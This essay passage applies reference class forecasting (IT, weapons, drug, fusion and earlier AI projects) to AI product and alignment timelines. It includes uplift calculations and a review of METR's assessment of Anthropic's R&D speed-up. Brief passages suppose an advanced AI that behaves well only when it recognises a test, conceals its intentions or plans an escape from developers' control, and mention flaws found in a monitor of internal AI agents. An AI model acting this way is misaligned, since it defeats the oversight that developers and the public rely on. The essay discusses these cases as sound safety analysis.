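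Flyvbjerg makes a better argument when he separates physical likeness from statistical likeness. Two projects can look nothing alike and still run late for the same reasons. According to *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013), forecasters for a railway called the A-Train said projects are unique and so can't be compared with benchmarks. Every railway does have its own route and stations, but rail projects as a group tend to cost more and carry fewer people than planned.

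A Swedish official once used this idea to make a forecast from a very imperfect reference class. He had to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear plants and storing the waste, which no country had done on that scale. Flyvbjerg told him he had no data and couldn't help. The official noticed that his consultants had put the risk of an overrun below the known risk for roads and railways, which seemed absurd for such unfamiliar work. He proposed using the transport figures as a minimum and raising the estimate as evidence came in, and Sweden adopted the method. The comparison was right to suggest a higher risk than the consultants had estimated, but it was a poor guide to how much higher. The average overrun on nuclear waste storage has since proved to be about six times the average for rail.

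### Six candidate classes

The table compares six classes that people might use for AI. The delay column mixes several measures because the records do.

| Class | Sample | Typical delay | Failed or abandoned | Closest likeness to AI | Weakest likeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large IT projects | Thousands of finished projects, fewer with dates | 20–25% longer than planned | Unknown, since the records omit cancelled projects | Software whose parts must work together | Most use technology that already works |
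| Driverless cars | Eight well-known promises | Delay ratios from 1 to over 7 | One abandoned, four unfulfilled | Learned systems that meet rare cases | One mistake can kill, and growth needs vehicles |
| Weapons begun with immature technology | Part of a group of 27 US programmes | Over 20 months | Not in the averages | A promised date before the technology works in real conditions | Hardware, few units and one main customer |
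| Drugs, from first promise to approval | 101 promising discoveries | No forecast dates to compare | About 95% unlicensed after some 20 years | Early success that must hold up in varied people | Each trial takes years |
| Nuclear fusion | Two large experiments | Delay ratios of 2.8 and 4.3 | No power station yet | An open scientific problem | Each machine costs billions |
| Earlier AI products | A handful, such as coding assistants and radiology tools | From almost none to over ten years | Unknown, since dropped products leave few records | The same technology and often the same companies | Models have changed greatly since |

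The weapons data come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. It calls a technology mature if someone has shown that it works in the setting where it will be used. In GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), programmes that began development with mature technologies were less than a month late on average, while those that began with immature ones were more than 20 months late. Development costs rose by 2.6 percent in the mature group and 32.3 percent in the immature group.

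Those figures probably overstate the benefit of early maturity, which appears in them to prevent almost all delay. Only 16 percent of the programmes GAO assessed had begun with mature technologies. If the same share held among the 27 with full data, the mature group contained about four programmes. Two years earlier, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) had reported average delays of 7 months for mature programmes and 13 for immature ones, or 9 and 13 percent of the schedule. The difference in development cost growth is more consistent. Costs grew by 9 percent for mature programmes and 41 percent for immature ones in the 2005 report, and by 4.8 and 34.9 percent in the next year's.

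GAO also compared its definition of maturity with the Defense Department's looser one, which accepts a test in a "relevant" environment instead of a realistic one. Costs grew by about 8.4 percent in programmes that met the looser standard, over three times as much as in those that met GAO's. For an AI company, the equivalent question is whether, when it announces a date, its model has already worked on customers' real tasks or only on a benchmark that resembles them.

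GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major weapons still take more than 12 years to deliver on average. The Defense Department created a faster track for programmes that should take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 that joined it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies.

Drug development has the best-documented failures. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed 101 discoveries, published in leading journals between 1979 and 1983, that showed clear promise for medical use. About twenty years later, five had led to licensed treatments and only one was in wide use. The discoverers rarely gave dates, so the study can show how rare success is and how long it takes, but not how wrong the forecasts were.

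Fusion projects have target dates that can be checked against results, but there are very few such projects. The countries building ITER, a large experimental reactor in France, agreed on the project in 2006 and expected to start it up in 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034. The National Ignition Facility in California opened in 2009 and aimed by 2012 to get more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers put in. It succeeded in December 2022. The pellet released about 3 megajoules, but the lasers had drawn roughly 300 from the grid, so a power station is still a long way off.

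### What makes a class fair?

A useful comparison class needs a fixed starting date for each project. GAO measures delay from the first full estimate at the start of development, so its programmes are comparable. AI products often lack such a date. Waymo's last stretch lasted 25, 13 or 6 years depending on which demo you start from, so a forecaster could choose the demo that gives the answer they want.

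The end has to be equally clear. A drug is finished when a regulator approves it, and Apollo was finished when astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. "Fusion works" could mean the 2022 experiment or a power station that sells electricity, and the two may be decades apart.

Abandoned projects also belong in the comparison class. Suppose teams finish 60 percent of textbooks like Kahneman's, with completion times spread evenly between seven and ten years, and abandon the rest. The median finished book takes eight and a half years, but a new team doesn't reach a 50 percent chance of having finished until nine and a half years, and its chance never reaches 90 percent. After twenty years, far fewer than half of the 101 medical discoveries had succeeded.

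A list of finished products leaves out projects like the US Airborne Laser, a laser in a Boeing 747 meant to destroy missiles just after launch. In 2005 only one of its seven critical technologies was fully mature, and GAO warned that its main test could slip from that year to 2008. It did not shoot down a test missile until 2010, and the Pentagon cancelled it the following year, before it became a dependable weapon.

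Projects in the comparison group should also have similarly serious failures, so coding assistants are a poor guide to driverless cars even though both depend on neural networks.

Finally, the builders should be able to test and correct their work at a similar speed. A team that updates its software every week gets about 500 attempts in ten years, while a drug developer may complete one full set of human trials in that time. Ten years of delay in medicine could therefore correspond to a few months in software, or to no delay at all if the software team learns enough from each attempt.

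None of the six classes passes every test. The data on IT projects have clear budgets and dates but omit cancelled projects, while the data on drugs include cancelled projects but largely lack clear budgets and dates. As a further check, Yudkowsky has suggested asking whether the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from each other. If it does, the forecaster is drawing an analogy, which can still suggest what might go wrong, but the class's average delay deserves little weight.

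### An office software agent

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to process its staff's expense claims. It can count the project as starting on the day it approved it and ending once the agent has handled at least 99 percent of claims correctly for three months, without anyone checking each one. With a few thousand claims a month, the company would soon have enough cases to tell whether the agent had met that standard.

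Mistakes also cost about as much as they do in ordinary office software, and testing is about as fast. A typical mistake pays someone the wrong amount, which an accountant can reverse. The developers can test a new version on last year's claims overnight and try it on a tenth of new claims the next day. Large IT projects are therefore a fair first comparison. The company's own earlier software rollouts, including any it dropped, are a better one if there are enough of them. Comparing the system to drug development or fusion would make the forecast far too pessimistic, because people in those fields learn from failure in almost entirely different ways.

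A vendor that sells the same agent to hundreds of companies can also record every promised date, follow up with every customer and find out what predicts delay. For example, having old accounting software might predict delay better than the size of the company does. Within a year or two, the vendor would have its own reference class and enough forecasts to check whether its probabilities were right.

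The main weakness of using past projects for comparison is that they go out of date. A 2024 rollout might have taken a year because the model misread receipts, which a 2026 model may not do. Delays caused by slow approvals or missing records would remain. It makes sense to keep the older cases but sort them by cause of delay, and to give more weight to recent rollouts when the model caused the delay.

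### A claim that a superhuman system is aligned

A developer's claim that a superhuman AI system will be aligned by 2030 is much harder to compare with past projects. The starting date could be the launch of a team, the first work on the problem decades ago or the day the system exists. OpenAI's 2023 plan had a start and a four-year deadline, but the researchers OpenAI had to convince might never agree, or might all be wrongly convinced.

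Abandoned work is also hard to count, because research programmes often change their aims instead of closing. The harm from an AI failure may have no precedent in the table, since a superhuman system that isn't aligned could do irreversible damage, whereas a failed fusion experiment wastes money and time.

AI may differ most from past projects in the number of attempts it allows. Expense claims, drug trials and even fusion experiments all let people learn from real failures and try again. Developers can test weaker AI models as often as they like, but a system much more capable than its testers might behave well because it recognises a test, and its first serious failure could prevent another attempt.

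Whether alignment is so different from past projects depends on how closely each generation of AI resembles the one before. If a superhuman system is only slightly different from its predecessor, each earlier model counts as a trial, and the history of safety work on those models is a reasonable comparison. But if the problem changes at some point because AI gains abilities such as hiding its intentions, that history covers only the easier part. Good behaviour in earlier models can't show which is true, because we would expect it in either case.

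Flyvbjerg and colleagues advise breaking a project with no direct precedent into parts that do have one. Nobody had been to the Moon before Apollo, but NASA's leaders insisted that most of the knowledge they needed already existed from earlier spaceflights. A bank manager told the researchers that teams who thought their projects were unique found plenty to learn from others once they had split the work into specific tasks.

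Parts of an alignment programme also resemble past projects. Building secure computing facilities is like other large IT projects, and outside review of a safety argument is like the approval of a drug or an aircraft. Defences against manipulation have their own track record, in which image classifiers gained about a third of a nine of reliability in seven years. But there is no good precedent for concluding that a system we are unable to check is safe because every test went well, and the whole safety claim depends on that step.

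The Swedish official treated the known parts, roads and railways, as a minimum, and he had good reason to think his project was riskier than those. That reasoning is weaker for alignment dates, because AI agents already do some of the research and might finish parts of it faster than any past project. The comparison would give a minimum only for work that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for evidence from real use or getting people to agree on what counts as proof.

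## How should alignment timelines be adjusted?

An alignment timeline is an estimate of when methods for making advanced AI reliably act as intended will be ready for use. The record of past projects is a good reason to add time to an estimate from the team doing the work, but there is much less reason to add time to a neutral forecaster's. The date also means little without an estimate of when the systems that need these methods will arrive. Methods that take six years would be ready in time if those systems took ten years, but not if they took four.

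### Adding an uplift

Reference class forecasting adjusts an estimate using the distribution of past overruns on similar projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes its first practical use, on British transport projects in 2004. The UK Treasury had found "a demonstrated, systematic tendency" towards optimism in appraisals of public projects, and had told departments to adjust their estimates using data from earlier projects.

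The method lets a planner adjust an estimate without predicting what will go wrong on the new project. The planner first chooses a class of finished projects that is large enough for statistics and similar enough for a fair comparison, then works out what share of them overran by each amount. Finally, the planner decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable and adds enough to the estimate to bring the risk down to that level. The added amount is called the uplift.

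In Flyvbjerg's records of 172 road projects, 80 percent overran by no more than 32 percent. A planner who estimates a motorway at £100 million and wants an 80 percent chance of staying within budget should therefore ask for £132 million.

| Type of project | Past projects | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
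| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

For IT systems, the category closest to AI, Flyvbjerg had no probability distribution and gave only a range of 10 to 200 percent. The figures for bridges and tunnels are also uncertain, because only about seven of the 34 projects overran by more than 55 percent. The real chance of staying within budget with that uplift could easily be 70 or 90 percent.

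Flyvbjerg recommends the 50 percent level for investors with many projects, because savings on one can pay for overruns on another. Someone with a single project and no further money should use 80 or 90 percent. An alignment programme is more like the single project. If a dangerous system arrives before the methods to control it, finishing some other safety project early won't make up for that.

In October 2004 the engineering firm Arup used the new uplifts to check the budget for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the rail uplifts to the base cost and got £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. Arup thought even these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts are for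 projects at the point of decision and the tram line was at an earlier stage.

### Does the method improve forecasts?

Flyvbjerg could not show in his paper that the British uplifts had worked, because the government had introduced them less than two years before. He and his colleagues had reviewed several hundred older transport forecasts, but none used the method, so that review couldn't test it either. The Edinburgh case doesn't show whether the uplifts worked, since the line that opened in 2014 combined parts of the proposed route with parts of another.

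His evidence came mainly from psychology. In one experiment, new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84 percent of their peers. The experimenters first asked a second group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and this group's ratings were 20 percent lower. The second group was still overconfident. Rating yourself against classmates is also quite different from estimating the cost of a railway.

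In Buehler's experiments with student assignments, using past finishing times removed the students' optimism but did not make individual predictions more accurate. A planner can reasonably expect an uplift to timelines to work the same way, correcting the average of many estimates without showing which project will be late.

The British uplifts can be tested by checking whether about four in five projects stay within budgets raised to give them an 80 percent chance of doing so. Even a good result could mislead, though. Flyvbjerg quotes a construction saying that reserves "will be spent simply because they are there". If every road budget rose by 32 percent and contractors spent all of it, the forecasts would look accurate, but the roads would cost more.

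Dishonest promoters can also defeat the method. A promoter who wants a motorway to appear to cost £100 million can submit an estimate of £76 million, knowing the uplift will raise it to about that figure. Flyvbjerg therefore wants independent reviewers to check forecasts, and penalties for people who consistently produce misleading ones.

### Correcting the same error twice

An uplift measures how far builders' estimates have fallen short of outcomes, so it applies only to a builder's estimate that nobody has already corrected. The promoters' total of £320 million already included £64 million to allow for some of the same optimism. If Arup had applied the 57 percent uplift to that total, it would have got £502 million instead of £400 million.

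It is easy to correct an alignment timeline twice for the same expected delay. Suppose a safety team plans to finish in two years, and comparable teams have typically taken 50 percent longer than they planned. The corrected estimate is three years. A neutral forecaster who knows that record might also say three years. If someone reads that forecast and adds another 50 percent because projects run late, the estimate becomes four and a half years. That is 125 percent longer than the team's plan, when the evidence supported adding only 50 percent.

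Neutral forecasters also make mistakes, but not necessarily in the same direction. When Levermore stretched the dates from the 2016 survey of AI researchers by a factor of 1.5, the forecasts' accuracy score got worse. Stretching a neutral alignment forecast would require evidence that the forecaster's earlier dates for similar work were too early, and few if any forecasters have a scored record on alignment. It makes more sense to ask them whether their date already allows for delays, and which past cases they based that allowance on.

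Flyvbjerg applies a similar rule to builders. They can use a smaller uplift than their peers only if they have evidence that they estimate better, and they should use a larger one if they estimate worse.

Double counting can also make capability forecasts too early. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, partly because of evidence that AI research had sped up. Anyone who then halves the time remaining until those dates because research is now twice as fast is counting the speed-up twice.

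### Which will be ready first?

Safety depends on whether alignment methods are ready before the systems that need them. A simple calculation shows how much adjusting either date can change the answer. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of when anything will happen.

Assume that the time until alignment methods are ready has a median of three years, and that the time until the dangerous systems arrive has the same median. Assume also that both times are log-normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm, and independent of each other. Each then has an 80 percent chance of falling between 1.6 and 5.7 years. The difference between the two logarithms follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. If the medians are *a* for alignment and *c* for capability, the chance that alignment comes first is

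Φ(ln(*c*/*a*)/0.71),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

| Adjustment | Alignment median | Capability median | Chance that alignment comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 years | 3 years | 50% |
| Stretch alignment by 1.5 | 4.5 years | 3 years | 28% |
| Stretch both by 1.5 | 4.5 years | 4.5 years | 50% |
| Stretch alignment by 1.5 and halve capability | 4.5 years | 1.5 years | 6% |

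Someone who believes everything takes longer than expected by the same proportion therefore has no reason to change the odds. But if the three years for alignment already allowed for delays, stretching them again would count those delays twice and wrongly cut the odds from 50 to 28 percent.

A plan in which alignment is due slightly before capability is also less safe than it looks. If the median time to completion is two years for alignment and three for capability, alignment still has a 28 percent chance of finishing second. To have a 90 percent chance of finishing first, it would need a median of about 1.2 years.

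The two times are unlikely to be independent, because better AI could bring both forward. If the correlation between their logarithms were 0.8, the 28 percent in the second row would fall to 10 percent, since the two dates would tend to move together and alignment would seldom catch up. Greater uncertainty would raise the figure. With no correlation and a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, it would be 39 percent.

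### Is it fair to stretch only the alignment date?

The best argument for adjusting alignment timelines is that since 2021, first successes in AI have mostly come earlier than forecast, while dependable products have often come later. Some dangerous abilities need only a first success, such as one working cyberattack in 50 attempts, while alignment methods have to work almost every time. On this view, dangerous capabilities would arrive early, as the mathematical proofs of 2026 did, and alignment would arrive late, as robotaxis did.

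Companies set most of the dates that were missed, while most of the results that arrived earlier than predicted beat the predictions of neutral forecasters. The record is therefore good evidence for lengthening a safety team's own plan, but weak evidence for moving a neutral forecast of when alignment will be ready to a later date.

Some dangerous AI systems would also have to be dependable. An AI that had only one chance to escape its developers' control would need a long series of steps to go right, so its arrival date could slip for the same reasons as a robotaxi's. Automated AI research can tolerate more failures because developers can discard failed experiments. AI that greatly speeds up research could therefore arrive well before AI that can reliably act alone for months, and forecasters should give them separate dates.

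Pushing back only the alignment date is reasonable when that date comes from a builder's plan and the capability date comes from a neutral forecast. When both dates come from neutral forecasts, the gap between first successes and dependable products is a reason to give more weight to a very late alignment date, but not to multiply the whole forecast by 1.5.

### What has sped up at Anthropic?

The last row of the table assumes that dangerous systems arrive in half the expected time. The best outside evidence on whether AI research is speeding up that much is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal data on unreleased models but did not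 try those models.

METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but the estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the team agreed with it.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR relied more on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it because it might help competitors, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

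METR's guess that about 80 percent of the speed-up comes from AI may be too high. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but researchers also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase compute for experiments as its researchers got faster, and that including it lowers AI's share to less than half.

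In Tadepalli's model, the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling the speed through labour alone would take 7.4 times as much labour. If computing power for experiments also doubled, 4.2 times as much labour would be enough. AI could therefore be contributing much less than the overall speed-up suggests, depending on how much Anthropic expanded its experiments.

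Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a much larger increase in labour. Training compute has not grown faster, so the whole speed-up must come from software improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

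In the interviews, one researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more of them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. So AI seems to be speeding up coding and experiments with clear results, while people still make most of the important choices about what to try.

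METR did not measure how much faster safety research was going. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate that safety took about 6 percent of research compute in one week of July. That is a small share, though safety work may need less computing power than capability work.

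Capability research could speed up further. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't judge how thorough it was.

### Could AI speed up alignment by as much?

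Much alignment research consists of coding and experiments, and Anthropic's August study showed that AI agents can reduce failures that a benchmark measures. It is less clear whether agents can do work that no test can score, such as deciding whether a safety argument is sound.

Suppose AI does a share *s* of alignment work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. If the work must be done in sequence, the total time falls to (1 − *s*) + *s*/10 of the original. We can apply this formula to the worst case above, where the median is 4.5 years for alignment and 1.5 years for capability.

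| Share of alignment work that AI speeds up tenfold | New alignment median | Chance that alignment comes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.5 years | 6% |
| 20% | 3.7 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.5 years | 24% |
| 80% | 1.3 years | 60% |

AI would have to speed up about three quarters of alignment work tenfold just to bring the odds back to even. Nobody knows the real share. It could be high if most of the remaining problems resemble those in the August study, and low if the hardest part is knowing whether to trust a system that people can't check. The tenfold speedup is also only an assumption, close to Cotra's figure for capability researchers.

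Another reply to the pessimistic calculation is that the first dangerous systems may not need perfect alignment. If people can check an AI's work, limit its access and shut it down, they might tolerate misbehaviour in one task out of 1,000. Suppose methods good enough for such a system take half as long to develop as full alignment, with a median of 2.25 years instead of 4.5. If the system itself has a median of three years, the methods have a 66 percent chance of being ready first.

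But developers would then need better methods in time for each more capable generation. If they had an independent 90 percent chance of being ready for each of five generations, their chance of being ready for all five would be 59 percent. This approach also relies on good monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live system, but METR has not verified this.

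Finally, adding time to a schedule may itself cause delay. A team with three years to do two years' work may start slowly, add features or lose staff to more urgent projects. This is a good reason not to give the team the corrected date as its deadline, but the company can still use that date to plan. The team can aim to finish in two years while the company schedules its releases on the assumption that the work will take three or four.

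### Ranges and end points

A company that plans around one date will be unprepared if the date is wrong. Under the assumptions above, if the median forecast for capability is three years, there is a one-in-five chance that the AI systems arrive within two years and the same chance that they take more than four and a half. The company might therefore build a simple monitoring system now, in case the AI systems arrive early, and start a research programme that needs four years. That programme would have a 28 percent chance of finishing before the AI systems arrive, but it could still be worth funding if success would make a large difference.

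A range lets people pick whichever end suits them. An executive who wants to release a model can cite the late end of the capability range, and one who wants a bigger safety budget can cite the early end. Attaching probabilities helps, because someone can later check whether about 80 percent of outcomes fell inside the forecaster's 80 percent ranges. It also helps to agree beforehand what the company will do if the early case comes true.

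A forecast range is useful only if people agree on what it forecasts, and "alignment is solved" is too vague for anyone to judge whether it happened on time. A safety team could instead aim for a model that takes a forbidden action in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts when outside testers know its defences and have two weeks to defeat them. Developers may then train for that test and neglect whatever it leaves out. Tests also go out of date, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Keeping some tests secret and writing new ones for each model would reduce both problems but make progress harder to compare over time.

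### Releasing a model when the evidence is ready

A company can also decide what evidence it needs before releasing a model and leave the date open. Without a fixed date, it has one less reason to cut testing short, but people may still disagree about whether the evidence is good enough.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which roughly means AI has doubled the pace of progress. In August 2026 the company said in the public version of a report that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the claim was less certain in the private version, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had.

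A threshold of 2 is hard to use when plausible estimates run from 1.3 to 3. A company could act at a lower figure, such as 1.5, without waiting for certainty, although this would cause more false alarms. It could also let an outside group decide. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why that might matter. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

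Conditions on public release also don't cover how the company uses a model internally. Brinsa points out that a model can be helping to build its successor before the public knows it exists. If the main danger comes from automated research, the company needs the evidence before its own staff start using the model widely.

### Keeping time for testing

Some of the testing time is easy to estimate. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model makes a certain ordinary error less than once in 10,000 tasks, and can run 1,000 independent tests a day. By the rule of three, the model must complete 30,000 tests without a failure, which takes 30 days. Even a model that fails only once in 100,000 tasks will need a second attempt about a quarter of the time. Two attempts give it a 93 percent chance of passing, provided the developer's changes don't make it worse, so the schedule should allow 60 days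 plus the time to find and fix the fault.

Earlier work tends to use up any time held in reserve. If training runs a month late and the launch date stays fixed, the developers lose a month of testing. Someone outside the development team should control the reserve, and the launch date should move when development runs late. But a rival with weaker standards might then release first and win customers.

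### Slowing capability work

In the illustrative calculation, lengthening the capability timeline by the same factor of 1.5 as the alignment timeline raises the chance that alignment comes first from 28 percent back to 50 percent. Amodei argued for a similar slowdown in September 2026, urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that he wanted safety measures to have time to catch up. Amodei added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that control over AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

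Slowing capability development would help less if it also slowed alignment research, which could happen if researchers need newer models to study. Suppose the median timeline for alignment is 4.5 years, and a slowdown doubles the median timeline for capability from three years to six. The chance that alignment comes first would rise from 28 to 66 percent if alignment research kept its old speed, but only to 43 percent if the slowdown made alignment take 1.5 times as long.

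The main practical objection is competition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*, Anthropic has said that a halt by one company would change who leads but achieve nothing wider. It would pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, which Tom's Hardware thought would obviously never happen. The condition is certainly demanding, but a single company could still take smaller steps. If the July figure is typical, Anthropic could double safety's share of research compute, from 6 to 12 percent, by cutting the compute for all other research by about a sixteenth. This would do little good if safety research lacks judgment rather than compute.

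An agreement between companies would need something outsiders can count. Tadepalli's analysis favours limiting computing power for research, because this would slow progress more if experiments explain much of the speed-up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how they divide their computing power. It also says Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures like these. The evaluators would need to see how computing power is divided between capabilities and safety, a figure METR had planned to check before Anthropic dropped it.
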